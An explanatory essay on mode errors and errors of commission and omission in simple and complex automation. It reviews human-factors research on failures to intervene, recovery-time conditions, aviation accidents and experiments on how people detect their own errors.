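# Errors of commission and omission in simple and complex automation, and the role of short feedback loops

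## Modes, mode errors, and the two kinds of error

The letter keys on a computer keyboard produce small letters when Caps Lock is off and capitals when it is on. A typist who has hit Caps Lock by accident looks up, sees half a sentence in capitals, deletes it, turns Caps Lock off and carries on, having lost a few seconds and a few characters.

### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a state of a device that determines what a given input will do or how the device will behave. The keyboard has two modes, and the typist has made a mode error. A mode error is an action, or a failure to act, that would suit one mode when the device is in another. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1981) traced the term to early text editors that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. People often typed new text while the editor was waiting for a command,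 or typed commands into the middle of their text.

Most such errors were a nuisance, but a few were much worse. In an experimental editor that Norman describes, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then the ability to undo the damage. The error was of the same kind as the typist's and just as easy to make.

A feedback loop is the path from an action or a mode change, through its visible effects, back to the person who can correct it. The loop for Caps Lock is extremely short, since each wrong letter appears on the screen as the typist presses the key. The recovery window is the time between an error and the point after which nobody can prevent its harm. The typist's window lasts at least until the document is sent. The window for the user of the experimental editor closed almost at once, so a short loop was of little use. Norman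 adds that people catch an error only if they are comparing what happened with what they expected and can notice a difference.

Modes are common in household equipment, usually because a product has more functions than buttons. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a universal remote control that works a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. Someone presses the "VCR" button, starts a film, and then gets a phone call. They press "mute" and nothing happens, because muting is a television command and the remote is still in video recorder mode. The remote has no display and its buttons look the same in every mode, so the user has to remember which mode button they pressed last. The user learns at once that something is wrong, but the remote doesn't show what.

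The remote does nothing until someone presses a button. Other devices keep working after a person gives an instruction, and this changes the person's job. In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automation and monitors it instead of controlling the process by hand. Norman (1980) observed in *Errors in Human Performance* that pilots, ships' crews and nuclear plant operators were becoming more like managers than skilled handlers of controls. A driver who sets a cruise control to 60 miles per hour is also a supervisor in a small way.

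Some automation also makes indirect mode changes, which the operator did not explicitly command. For example, an autopilot may switch modes when it reaches an altitude the pilot entered earlier. A supervisor of such a system needs mode awareness, which means knowing which mode is active, what it will do next and when it will change, whereas a keyboard user needs to know only the current mode.

### Commission and omission

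An error of commission is doing something wrong, or doing the right thing at the wrong time. An error of omission is failing to do something the situation required. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) divides errors of commission into choosing the wrong tool or method, acting in the wrong order, and getting the timing wrong. A person can omit a single step or a whole task. The typist's stray capitals are an error of commission, and so is typing the word "edit" in the wrong mode.

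The terms "error of commission" and "error of omission" describe what an onlooker could see. Psychologists use other terms for what went wrong in the person's head. A slip is a right intention carried out wrongly, a lapse is a right intention forgotten, and a mistake is a wrong intention. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of James Reason's book *The Human Contribution*, gives examples from medicine. A physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney problems has made a mistake, because the physician correctly carried out a bad plan.

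Alexander classifies slips and mistakes as errors of commission, and lapses as errors of omission. *Errors of Commission in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2018) classifies them the same way in a review of human reliability analysis, the branch of engineering that estimates how often people in places like nuclear plants will make errors.

This works as a first approximation, but Reason's own examples don't fit it neatly. He lists the nurse's late dose as a lapse, while Alexander counts an action at the wrong time as a commission. Reason also describes a junior doctor who leaves the antibiotic dose unadjusted because they do not know that kidney patients need a different one. This is clearly an omission, but the doctor forgot nothing, and Reason classifies it as a mistake. He argues that an omission can start at any of four stages. A person may never see the need for the action, forget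 the intention before the time comes, leave out the action while carrying out the sequence, or fail to notice the omission when checking progress.

A supervisor of an automated system may omit a necessary action because they believe the machine is in a different mode, without having forgotten anything. Anyone who treats every omission as a memory lapse may miss this false belief.

### Three things called omission

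The literature uses "omission" for at least three different events.

The oldest and simplest kind of omission is forgetting or skipping a step in one's own task. Norman's example is someone who sets up a coffee maker but leaves out the water. Reason's is someone who goes out meaning to post a letter and comes home to find it on the hall table. The first case involves hardly any automation, and the second involves none. Norman remarks that such errors are harder to notice than wrong actions. If a person has forgotten both the act and the intention behind it, there is little to alert them or anyone watching.

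A failure to intervene is an omission in which a person lets automation continue doing something it should not. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) uses "omission" in this sense when discussing supervisory control. For example, a sprinkler on a timer might water a lawn during a rainstorm while the owner sits indoors. The owner may have set the timer correctly, but made an error by leaving the sprinkler running in the rain.

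Andre and Degani tell a story that comes close to this sense and also shows how hard it can be to sort errors into the two kinds. Degani was driving on a highway on a rainy night and set the cruise control at about 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped and traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal to go 60, which overrode the cruise control without switching it off. By the time he reached his exit some ten miles later, he had forgotten that it was still on, and that car had no indicator to show it. He lifted his foot, expecting to coast down the ramp and take the turn at the end slowly. Just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into the intersection, which happened to be empty.

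An analyst could fairly call this a failure to intervene, since the driver left the automation engaged when he should have switched it off. It would also be fair to call it an error of commission, since he lifted his foot, which would have been right under manual control but was wrong in this car. The feedback doesn't settle the question either, because there was nothing to see for ten miles and then there was an unmistakable jolt.

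The remaining sense comes from research on decision aids, systems that watch for problems and alert people to them. An unprompted miss is an omission in which a person misses an event because a decision aid did not report it. For example, a writer who trusts a spelling checker might overlook "form" where they meant "from" because the program did not underline it. Skitka defines omission errors this way in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on a series of studies of decision aids. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise treats omissions and commissions as products of imperfect decision aids.

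In an unprompted miss, the spelling checker doesn't flag an error, and the writer assumes there is none. This differs from a failure to intervene, in which the machine is carrying out a harmful action that the user ought to stop.

Skitka's definition of "commission" is also narrower than the everyday one. It means following an aid's directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Accepting a spelling checker's bad suggestion would count, but the typist's capitals would not, because no aid recommended them.

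Such differences in definition affect the error counts. In one of Skitka's experiments, participants dealt with 100 events on a simulated flight display, and the aid failed to announce six of them. Skitka scored an omission only when a participant made no response at all to one of the six. Pressing the wrong button was not an omission, because it showed that the participant had noticed something, and it was not a commission in Skitka's sense, because the aid had given no directive to follow. Under Alexander's definitions, it would be a commission.

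According to He and colleagues, most safety assessments of nuclear plants assume that operators either carry out a procedure's response correctly or do not carry it out, and generally leave out the consequences of a wrong response. Nuclear engineers also define errors of commission in different ways. One widely used handbook counts any incorrect performance of a task, including doing too much or too little, while recent American guidance counts only an overt unsafe action that leaves the plant in a worse state. If an operator turns the wrong switch and turns it back before anything happens, that is an error of commission under the handbook's definition but probably not under the American one.

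Omission rates from a decision-aid experiment and from pilots' incident reports can differ even if people behave the same way in both, so a reader has to find out what each researcher counted before comparing them.

### Is a mode error a slip?

Norman classified mode errors as slips, which he defined as the performance of an action that the person did not intend. A user who types text into command mode did not intend to issue commands. They meant to insert a word, chose the right keys for inserting it, and pressed them accurately. Norman's later definition, in *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, fits mode errors even more closely, since it describes a slip as an error in which the user's intention was proper but the results did not conform to it.

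But classifying mode errors as slips was awkward from the start. In his 1980 report, Norman defined a mistake as anything that goes wrong up to and including the forming of an intention, and a slip as anything that goes wrong afterwards. He also named misclassifying the situation as a source of mistakes. A year later, he listed mode errors as slips that arise in forming the intention and described them as an "erroneous classification of the situation", although by his 1980 rule they should have been mistakes.

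Norman's 1981 category of mode errors also extended beyond devices. It included a person who reached up to remove glasses they were not wearing, and another who picked up a ringing office telephone and bellowed "Come in". Norman thought these errors might also have other causes. As in the text editor cases, each action would have been right in a different situation.

Woods and colleagues objected to the label on this point. They accepted that a mode error is, in one sense, a breakdown between intention and action. But the person has also lost track of the state of the device, which is a failure to assess the situation. Seen from outside, the action matches the intention, but its meaning depends on the active mode, which the person has wrong. Woods and colleagues concluded that a mode error mixes elements of both kinds of error. They suggest that people can lose track because modes tend to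 change at a different rhythm from a user's other actions. A person may set a mode once and then press dozens of keys whose effects all depend on it.

They also disputed that the user alone causes a mode error. The error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the second edition of their book, repeats the point and calls mode error a breakdown of the human-machine system.

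The objection seems right, and it has practical consequences. He and his colleagues observe that people recover from slips more easily than from mistakes, because someone who has slipped still has the correct intention, while someone who has made a mistake misunderstands the situation. The distinction hardly matters with Caps Lock, because the typist can see on the screen within seconds that their belief about the keyboard is false. A supervisor with a false belief about automation may get no such prompt, because the machine's behaviour may look consistent with the mode they think it is in.

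In the 1990s, Woods and colleagues and other human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, argued more broadly that people using simple devices with few modes make mostly errors of commission and discover them quickly. They argued that automation that runs on its own and changes its own modes adds failures to intervene, which can go unnoticed for a long time. This claim conflates the number of modes, the machine's autonomy and the delay of its feedback, which can vary independently. The universal remote, for example, has four modes but no autonomy.

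## The argument that complex automation adds failures to intervene

The argument starts from devices like text editors and the universal remote, which do nothing until someone presses a button. Woods and colleagues wrote that on such machines "the operator had to act for an error to occur", so a mode error was an error of commission.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, gave a similar account of early automation. It had few modes and usually one overall setting for each function, so the operator could find the current mode in one place on the display. It changed its mode or behaviour only in response to input. Losing track of the mode tended to do little harm, which they attributed partly to short feedback loops. Their impression was that operators "seemed" able to notice and correct their errors fairly quickly.

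*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), a book on safety engineering, repeated this account and gave a reason for it. Someone who has just done something is likely to check whether it worked. An action therefore helps recovery both by producing feedback and by drawing the person's attention to where the feedback will appear. A machine that acts by itself may update its display just as promptly, but the operator has no particular reason to be looking at it.

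### Three changes in the machines

Woods and colleagues thought three developments had made this picture outdated for airliners, operating rooms and other places where people supervise automation.

Automated systems gained more modes, and the modes began to affect one another. Designers could offer several levels of automation and several ways of doing the same job. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways pilots could change altitude with the flight management system, the computer that steers a modern airliner along a programmed route. Information about the active modes was also spread across several displays, each covering one part of the system, and pilots had to combine it to understand what the whole system was doing.

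Modes also became able to run for a long time on their own. A text editor in insert mode does nothing until the next keystroke, whereas a flight management system can fly an aircraft from shortly after takeoff through landing without further commands. This lengthens the delay between an instruction and its visible result. A pilot who enters the wrong descent altitude before departure may see nothing unusual until the aircraft nears its destination hours later.

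The remaining development was the indirect mode change. Leveson lists four ways in which a mode can change:

- The operator selects a new mode.
- The operator enters data, such as a target altitude, and this changes the mode, either always or only when the machine or the aircraft is in a certain state.
- The operator does nothing, but something happens in the process that the machine controls.
- The operator selects one mode and gets another, because of the state of the machine or the process at that moment.

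Operators can keep track of the mode by remembering their own commands only if every mode change is of the first kind in this list. In the 1990 crash at Bangalore, for instance, the pilot apparently entered a lower altitude, which triggered a descent mode he had not asked for.

A mode can also change and change back without any input from the pilot. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues described such a case in a flight management system loosely modelled on the MD-11 airliner's. If the aircraft is descending and exceeds its speed limit 750 feet above the altitude where the limit applies, the system stops the descent. It resumes the descent once the speed is three knots below the limit. A message about the speed appears on one screen and later disappears, but the display of active modes stays the same throughout, so the pilot cannot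 tell from it that the aircraft has entered or left a new mode.

Woods and colleagues concluded that an unintended mode could now go unnoticed for a long time, so supervisors could make errors of omission by failing to intervene, "in addition to errors of commission".

### Two small diagrams

A hypothetical greenhouse has a unit that blows warm air in HEAT mode and cold air in COOL mode, and a single button switches between them. In the basic model, only the grower can change the mode.

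```
                grower presses button
    [ HEAT ]  ------------------------>  [ COOL ]
              <------------------------
                grower presses button
```

A more expensive model has a sensor, which switches the unit from HEAT to COOL when the air warms past 28 °C.

```
                grower presses button
    [ HEAT ]  ------------------------>  [ COOL ]
        |     <------------------------      ^
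        |       grower presses button        |
        |                                    |
        +------------------------------------+
               air warms past 28 °C
```

With the basic model, a grower who starts the unit in HEAT can work out the mode by counting presses. It is in COOL after an odd number and in HEAT after an even number. With the sensor, the grower also has to know whether the air has passed 28 °C since the last press, which means being there, reading a record or looking at the unit. The mode would be easier to keep track of with a timer than with the sensor, because a grower who knew the timer's setting could predict when the mode would change.

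Suppose the grower expects a frosty night and puts the unit in HEAT at dawn. By noon, the sun has warmed the greenhouse past 28 °C and the sensor has switched the unit to COOL. Only the button can switch it back. If the grower never checks the unit, it blows cold air over the seedlings all night. The grower chose the right mode and forgot nothing, but failed to intervene after the sensor changed it.

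The same sensor can also lead to an error of commission. If the grower comes in just after the unit switches to cooling, finds the air stifling and presses the button to start cooling, the unit goes back to HEAT. With the basic model, pressing the button would have been correct.

Failures to intervene can also happen with the basic model. On a sunny day, it will keep blowing hot air over the seedlings until someone stops it, even though its mode has not changed since dawn. A failure to intervene requires only a machine that keeps doing something. An indirect mode change makes the failure harder to avoid, because the grower may be right about the mode when they leave, but the mode can change while they are away.

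### What "in addition to" means

Sarter and Woods in 1993, and Woods and colleagues the following year, described failures to intervene as a new possibility "in addition to" errors of commission. Neither passage implies that errors of commission become rare. One of their main examples, the Strasbourg crash, seems to have begun with such an error, when the pilots entered digits that would have been right in another mode.

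Leveson wrote that errors of commission are still the prevalent kind on relatively simple devices, but that studies of advanced aircraft automation find omissions to be "the dominant form of error". She credited this finding to Sarter and Woods. Her claim about frequency doesn't follow from the argument that automation makes more omissions possible, because automation could add a few omissions to a large number of commissions, or many of both. To show that omissions dominate, a researcher would have to count both kinds in the same flights.

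The premise about early devices also needs qualifying. Taken literally, the claim that an operator had to act for an error to occur is false, because people also made errors by leaving out steps, such as adding water to a coffee maker. Woods and colleagues recognized this earlier in the same book, where they remarked that devices on which a few keys do many things invite omitted steps, because users have to remember long and arbitrary sequences. These omissions can occur even if the device does nothing by itself.

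Sarter and Woods had worded the claim more carefully, writing that on simpler devices a lack of mode awareness mattered only if the operator then did something that produced unwanted behaviour. That wording excludes the coffee maker, where the person has skipped a step.

A mode error can still lead to an omission on a device that only responds to input. Someone filming a school play may believe that the camera is recording when it is on standby, so they don't press the button, and they go home with no film. This is a mode error and an omission, but it isn't a failure to intervene, because the camera was not doing anything that they needed to stop.

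If the claim is limited to failures to intervene, it is true almost by definition, because a person can fail to stop a machine only when it is doing something. Evidence can still test whether these failures stay hidden longer than errors on simple devices, and whether people have more trouble recovering from them.

### The time available for recovery

Leveson takes from the engineer Jens Rasmussen the idea of an error-tolerant system, in which people can see their errors within a certain time and reverse them before the consequences become unacceptable. This amounts to a condition on timing. A person recovers from an error, or from an unwanted mode change, only if

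**detection + diagnosis + correction and system response < recovery window**

Detection is the time until the person notices that something is wrong, and diagnosis is the time they then take to work out what it is. Correction includes both the person's action and the machine's response, since a heavy aircraft takes time to start climbing after the pilot pulls back on the controls.

In a hypothetical process with a recovery window of 20 seconds, the operator needs 8 seconds to diagnose a problem, and the correction and the system's response take another 6. That leaves the operator 6 seconds to notice the problem.

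If the operator enters a wrong value and sees the effect after 2 seconds, the whole recovery takes 16 seconds and succeeds. If the machine instead changes mode silently, the operator finds out only by checking the mode display, which they do every 60 seconds. Assuming the change is equally likely to happen at any moment between two checks, the probability of recovery is 6/60, or 10%, because the operator can recover only if the change happens in the last 6 seconds before a check. The average wait for the next check is 30 seconds, longer than the entire recovery window.

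If the machine signals the same mode change with a sound and the operator notices it within 2 seconds, recovery again takes 16 seconds and succeeds. The table adds two cases with a different delay or window.

| Event | Detection | Diagnosis and correction | Total | Recovery window | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input, effect visible at once | 2 s | 14 s | 16 s | 20 s | Yes |
| Silent mode change, check every 60 s | 0–60 s | 14 s | 14–74 s | 20 s | 10% of the time |
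| Announced mode change | 2 s | 14 s | 16 s | 20 s | Yes |
| Wrong input, effect visible after 30 s | 32 s | 14 s | 46 s | 20 s | No |
| Silent mode change in a slow process | 0–60 s | 14 s | 14–74 s | 300 s | Yes |

The condition does not depend on whether the error is one of commission or omission. A wrong input is an error of commission, but if its effect takes half a minute to appear, the operator in this example never recovers in time. A silent mode change in a process with a five-minute window is harmless as long as the operator keeps checking every minute. The number of modes and the machine's autonomy matter only if they change one of the times in the condition.

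More generally, if the checks are regular and the change comes at a random moment, the probability of recovery is the time left in the window after allowing for diagnosis and correction, divided by the interval between checks and capped at 100%. To be sure of catching a silent change in time in the 20-second process, the operator would have to check at least every 6 seconds, which would leave little time for anything else.

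Real supervisors do not check at regular intervals. Sarter and Woods observed that pilots do not need to watch the mode display continuously for much of a flight. They have to predict when the mode will change and look at the right moment. According to Leveson, some Airbus A320 pilots reported that they had given up the traditional fixed pattern for scanning instruments and instead looked wherever they expected the automation to do something. They could then neglect a reading for a long time if they did not expect it to change. Such pilots are least likely to look for an unexpected mode change, so a calculation that assumes random timing may be too optimistic.

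But pilots can also notice a mode change through its effects. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a summary of several years of cockpit research, found that crews usually discover a misunderstanding this way. For example, they realise that the automation is not doing what they thought only after the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun its descent, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Such behaviour is hard to miss, but by the time it appears, the crew has lost some of the time available for recovery, and Woods and Sarter warned that the remaining time may be too short.

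The times also depend on one another. Woods and Sarter described an "escalation principle", in which people have more information to process when a situation becomes more troubled or moves faster. Any extra work the automation creates therefore tends to arrive when people are least able to take it on. In the invented process, a busy operator might take 13 seconds to diagnose the problem instead of 8. Recovery would then take 21 seconds even with the announcement, which is one second too long.

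### Automation that works as designed

Pilots told Woods and Sarter that cockpit automation could be strong, silent and difficult to direct. Each complaint corresponds to part of the timing condition. Strong automation can make large changes to the flight, which can quickly use up the recovery window. Silent automation delays detection and diagnosis, and automation that is hard to direct delays correction.

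The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show that these problems can occur separately. A flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faster detection would have done little for either crew, because both knew that something was pushing the nose down. The first crew had little chance of diagnosing the cause because nobody had told the pilots that MCAS existed. The second crew had a procedure, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface with the manual wheel. Their only other option was to switch the electric trim back on, which also switched MCAS back on.

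Some commentators argued that the automation in these aircraft had not failed, because the control software responded to its input as its designers intended. Woods and Sarter had earlier heard the same objection from designers, who responded to breakdowns between pilots and automation by saying that the system had "performed as designed". In 2024, human factors researchers were still debating what should count as an automation failure.

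The dispute over the word "failure" affects how people count errors. On a narrow definition, a machine fails only when a part breaks or the software departs from its specification. By this definition, the greenhouse unit that chilled the seedlings did not fail, and neither does a flight management system when it changes mode silently, as designed. An analyst who uses this definition will find nothing wrong with the machine and will probably record a human error. A broader definition includes the sensors, the displays and the means for people to intervene, so the analyst can say that the whole system failed.

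The broader definition seems more useful for studying failures to intervene, because indirect mode changes are a normal part of how these machines work. A researcher who looked only at breakdowns would miss most of them.

### Number of modes, autonomy and delay

The argument is weakest where it assumes that simple devices give fast feedback. A chest freezer is simple: it has one switch and two modes, and it doesn't change modes by itself. Someone who accidentally knocks the switch off has made an error of commission, but they may not learn of it for days, because the food thaws slowly behind a closed lid.

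Omitted steps on simple equipment can stay hidden in the same way. Leveson notes that maintenance workers commonly forget to return equipment to its operating state after a repair or test, and that such an error set off the accident sequence at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. This step is easy to forget because it has no obvious connection with the rest of the job, and the omission may go unnoticed until the plant needs the equipment.

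Autonomous machines can also have short feedback loops. Antilock brakes make an indirect mode change when they start to release and reapply pressure without a command from the driver, and in many cars the driver immediately feels this as a shudder in the pedal.

A device with two modes can be confusing. Leveson describes an operating-room machine with one mode for warming up and another for normal use. It returned to warm-up mode whenever someone adjusted either of two settings, and it did not display the current mode or signal the change. Four conditions could set off an alarm, but the machine had only two alarm messages, and their meaning depended on the mode. A doctor who saw a message had to infer both the mode and the fault.

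Two other examples in Leveson's book come close to an experiment in which only the feedback changes. A nuclear plant replaced an analogue component that displayed alarms with a digital one. The people responsible argued that no safety analysis was necessary because the function was the same. When the old component failed, the screens went blank and the operators knew immediately. When the new one failed, the screens froze on a picture that looked normal. The alarm system had no more autonomy than before, but its failures had become much harder to detect.

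The other example is a launch control system that NASA was designing. Operators could temporarily turn off its alarms, and the display didn't show that they were off, so an operator who took over at a change of shift would have had no way of knowing. For the new operator, the mode would have changed without their command, although another person had changed it. Woods and colleagues made the same point about teams in general, that a machine is harder to keep track of when teammates can change its settings without the operator's consent.

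Later work by some of the same researchers relied less on the number of modes. In 1997, Leveson and colleagues identified six features of software design that can lead to mode confusion. Rodriguez and colleagues list them as ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, lack of appropriate feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and unintended side effects. The list does not include a large number of modes, and it separates indirect mode changes from poor feedback, so a design can have either one without the other.

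Researchers still sometimes treat complexity as a single property. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, began from the premise that mode confusion becomes more likely as systems grow more complex. That may well be true on average, but a designer can't use it to decide whether to remove modes, limit what the machine can do alone or improve the display.

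Woods and Sarter gave a more precise version in 1998. They wrote that automation is most likely to surprise people when three conditions coincide: the machine acts without having just been instructed to, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Under this account, extra modes can still do harm, because they give users more to learn and so more to misunderstand. But a machine with many modes need not surprise a user who understands them and can see which one is active.

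Woods and Sarter also found that in everyday flying, most breakdowns between crews and automation had no significant consequences. Pilots had learned to work around the awkward parts of their equipment. A misunderstanding about modes usually led to serious trouble only when combined with other problems, such as fatigue, poor crew coordination or an unusual situation the pilots hadn't been trained for.

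## Studies of how people catch errors in simple tasks and devices

Sarter and Woods had only an impression that operators of early automation corrected their errors quickly. By 1993, psychologists had been counting for about a decade how many errors people catch in their own work, mostly while solving problems or using a computer. The counts support the impression for tasks in which people soon see the result of an action and know what it should look like.

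### What detection requires

Someone who stirs salt into their coffee instead of sugar finds out at the first sip. Alexander lists three things that this kind of detection needs: feedback about the action or its result, an expected result, and a comparison of the two. The drinker tastes the coffee, expects it to be sweet, and notices the difference. Someone who had never drunk coffee might miss the mistake because they wouldn't know how it should taste.

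To detect an error, a person also has to connect the surprising result with something they did. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) takes this condition from Abigail Sellen, a psychologist who collected reports of everyday errors. A person who blames the milk when their coffee tastes wrong has noticed the problem without realizing that they made an error.

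An omission, unlike an action, doesn't prompt people to look for a result. If someone forgets to water a neighbour's plants, nothing happens at the house for days, and they have no reason to go and check. Blavier and colleagues conclude that omissions are harder to detect than any other error. People often catch them by later remembering what they meant to do, perhaps because they see the neighbour's car, or for no obvious reason.

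People also sometimes miss an omission because they believe they have already done what they only planned to do. Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues (1996), in *HCI in Italy*, recommended that software keep a log of actions that leave no lasting trace. Their scheduling program for a steel mill recorded the time of each command and saved a screenshot whenever the operator moved to a different layout. Such a log helps only if the operator doubts their memory enough to check it.

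Rizzo and colleagues also argued that comparing results with expectations is a better explanation of how people catch slips than of how they catch mistakes. A slip produces a result the person didn't intend, but a mistake may produce exactly what they planned, in which case they will notice the problem only if something about the result brings to mind knowledge they weren't using.

Mode errors can be easy or hard to notice. Leaving Caps Lock on produces visibly wrong letters, but someone filming a school play may not notice that the camera is on standby, because the viewfinder shows the same picture as it does while recording.

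### How many errors people catch

In *Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving*, Allwood (1984) asked 16 people to think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. According to Alexander, they caught 69% of their errors overall. They caught 87% of execution errors, which are similar to slips, but only 52% of errors in the choice of method, which are closer to mistakes.

Alexander doesn't report what share of skipped steps people caught, but the other numbers allow a rough estimate. Execution errors made up 62% of the total and method errors 21%. If those are shares of all errors, the two kinds account for about 65 of the 69 errors that people caught in every hundred. People therefore caught about 4 of the remaining 16 or so, roughly a quarter. A little over half of those remaining errors were skipped steps and most of the others were advanced mathematical errors, so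 the estimate covers both kinds together. It fits Alexander's reading that people in the study had trouble noticing their own omissions.

Allwood also recorded how people noticed each error. They spotted it directly, became suspicious of a result without knowing what was wrong with it, or found the error during a routine check that nothing in particular had prompted. Direct spotting caught 64% of the execution errors, suspicion 22% and routine checks 2%. For method errors, the figures were 23%, 26% and 5%.

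Three years later, Rizzo and another group of colleagues used the same categories in a study of 16 people searching a database. Participants made 1,277 errors and caught 1,097 of them, or 86%. In one condition, the difficulty of the task varied over four sessions. In the other, people looked for a different item each session, but always in the same record. The table gives the results as Alexander reports them. A rule-based mistake is using a familiar rule that is wrong or doesn't fit the situation, and a knowledge-based mistake is an error in working out a new problem.

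| Error and condition | Spotted directly | Found after suspicion | Found by routine check | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and lapses, varied difficulty | 72% | 4% | 7% | 16% |
| Slips and lapses, same record | 82% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Rule-based mistakes, varied difficulty | 42% | 35% | 9% | 14% |
| Rule-based mistakes, same record | 82% | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| Knowledge-based mistakes, varied difficulty | 15% | 57% | 10% | 18% |
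| Knowledge-based mistakes, same record | 29% | 37% | 2% | 32% |

People caught knowledge-based mistakes mainly because a result looked odd. Slow or ambiguous results should therefore hide mistakes more than slips, which people often recognise from the action itself. The study is less useful for understanding omissions because it put slips and lapses in one category, so it can't show whether people missed more lapses than slips.

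Routine checks again found few errors, at most 10% of any kind. People may already have found most errors by the time they checked, so this doesn't prove that checking works badly. But it means we can learn little from the high detection rates in these studies about how well people find errors when they can only check, as is often the case for supervisors.

Detection rates also vary widely with the task. *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982) found that people solving statistics problems caught 25 of 56 errors as they worked. Instructions to check each step eliminated nine, so at least 22 errors remained even with prompting. *Error-Detection, Task Characteristics, and Some Consequences for Software-Design* (Zapf, 1994) reported that computer users in a field study detected 96.5% of their errors. The rate was lower in two laboratory experiments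 with word processing, and errors in complex tasks were harder to detect. The computer helped with no more than 22% of detections.

In 1990, Sellen asked 75 people to report every error they made during the day and how they had noticed it. *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994) later analyzed nearly 600 of these errors. According to Alexander, people noticed 39.5% of the errors from the outcome and 11.2% from the action itself, as when a typist feels a finger hit the wrong key. Another person pointed out 15.6%. In 7.6% of cases, something physically stopped the person, for example when a door wouldn't open with the wrong key.

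The other 26.2% were lapses. Sellen set these aside because she thought people detected them by a fundamentally different process, in which something reminded them of what they had meant to do. Without the lapses, outcomes account for a little over half of the detections.

These percentages cover only errors that people noticed and wrote down, so they show how people catch errors but not how often. The diaries probably undercount omissions most, but they do include some lapses, so people notice at least some omissions.

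### Typing without seeing the words

None of these studies changed the speed of feedback while keeping the task the same. Pinet and Nozari, in *Electrophysiological correlates of monitoring in typing with and without visual feedback*, came close. Sixteen skilled typists heard words of seven or eight letters and had two seconds to type each one. They saw the letters as they typed in one condition, while in the other the screen stayed blank until time was up.

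The typists made errors in about a quarter of the words whether or not they could see the letters as they typed. They corrected 42% of their errors when they could see the letters and only 9% when they could not. In the second case, the display was delayed until after the time for correcting errors had passed, so the typists had to rely on touch and their own sense of what they had done.

But the typists noticed more of their errors than the 9% they corrected. Before the delayed word appeared, the researchers asked whether it was right, and the typists reported 54% of their errors. Some may have realised too late to correct the word, and others may have been reluctant to backspace through a word they couldn't see. The researchers didn't ask this question in the other condition, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the display helped people notice errors and how much it helped them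 correct them.

A display that responds quickly can also mislead. Scientific American's *Fingers Know When You Type Wrong* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly added typing errors to the words on the screen or corrected real ones. Expert typists tended to believe the screen and blamed themselves for errors they hadn't made. But their fingers paused slightly after real errors and not after the added ones, so the typists had two feedback loops, one through the hands and one through the screen.

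A supervisor of automation usually can't feel an error the way a typist feels a wrong keystroke. If the machine changes mode by itself, the supervisor has made no movement that could feel wrong.

### Mode errors in a text editor

Text editors like Norman's gave researchers a convenient way to study mode errors. In 1986, Monk tested a system that played a different sound with each keystroke depending on the current mode. *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) reports that this reduced mode errors by a third.

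Sellen and colleagues called Monk's sounds reactive feedback because users heard them only when they pressed a key. Proactive feedback, such as a continuous tone, would let users check the mode before acting. To test two kinds of proactive feedback, the researchers recruited 12 experts and 12 novices in vi, a text editor with a reputation for causing mode errors. Its letter keys move the cursor in one mode and insert text in the other.

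Participants had to move through a document and type "errorerror" after each word in capitals. Every few seconds, a second computer beeped and displayed a digit, and they had to turn to it and click the matching button. When they returned to the editor, they had to remember or work out which mode it was in.

In half the conditions, participants changed modes with the keyboard. In the other half, they held down an electric piano's sustain pedal while inserting text and released it to move the cursor. For each method, the researchers also compared an ordinary screen with one that turned dark pink in insert mode.

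Both the pedal and the pink screen significantly reduced mode errors, but the pedal reduced them more. The method of switching modes explained 11% to 16% of the variation in errors, depending on how strictly the researchers counted them, while the screen colour explained 4% to 5%. The pink screen gave no further benefit to experts using the pedal. The pedal also shortened the delay before participants resumed editing after an interruption, which the researchers took as a measure of uncertainty about the mode. The pink screen did not affect this delay.

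The pedal might have worked better only because it left the hands free. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 15 experts and added a latching pedal, which the user pressed once to enter insert mode and again to leave it. The held pedal produced significantly fewer mode errors than either the latching pedal or the keyboard. On the stricter count, the latching pedal was no better than the keyboard. The held pedal's advantage therefore seems to come from having to physically maintain the mode. The delay after interruptions did not differ significantly in this experiment, so the evidence about uncertainty is weaker than the evidence about errors.

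These experiments help separate three things that the argument about complex automation tends to combine. In every condition, the editor had two modes, never changed mode by itself, and showed the effects of a wrong keystroke on the screen at once. The conditions differed only in how users switched modes and what information they had about the current mode, yet the number of errors changed. A simple device with fast feedback can still cause many mode errors if it does not make the current mode obvious before the user acts.

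A held pedal can't help a person keep track of a mode that the machine selects for itself, so it is a limited model for automation. The pink screen is closer to what a designer could offer someone supervising an automated system, but it was less effective than the pedal.

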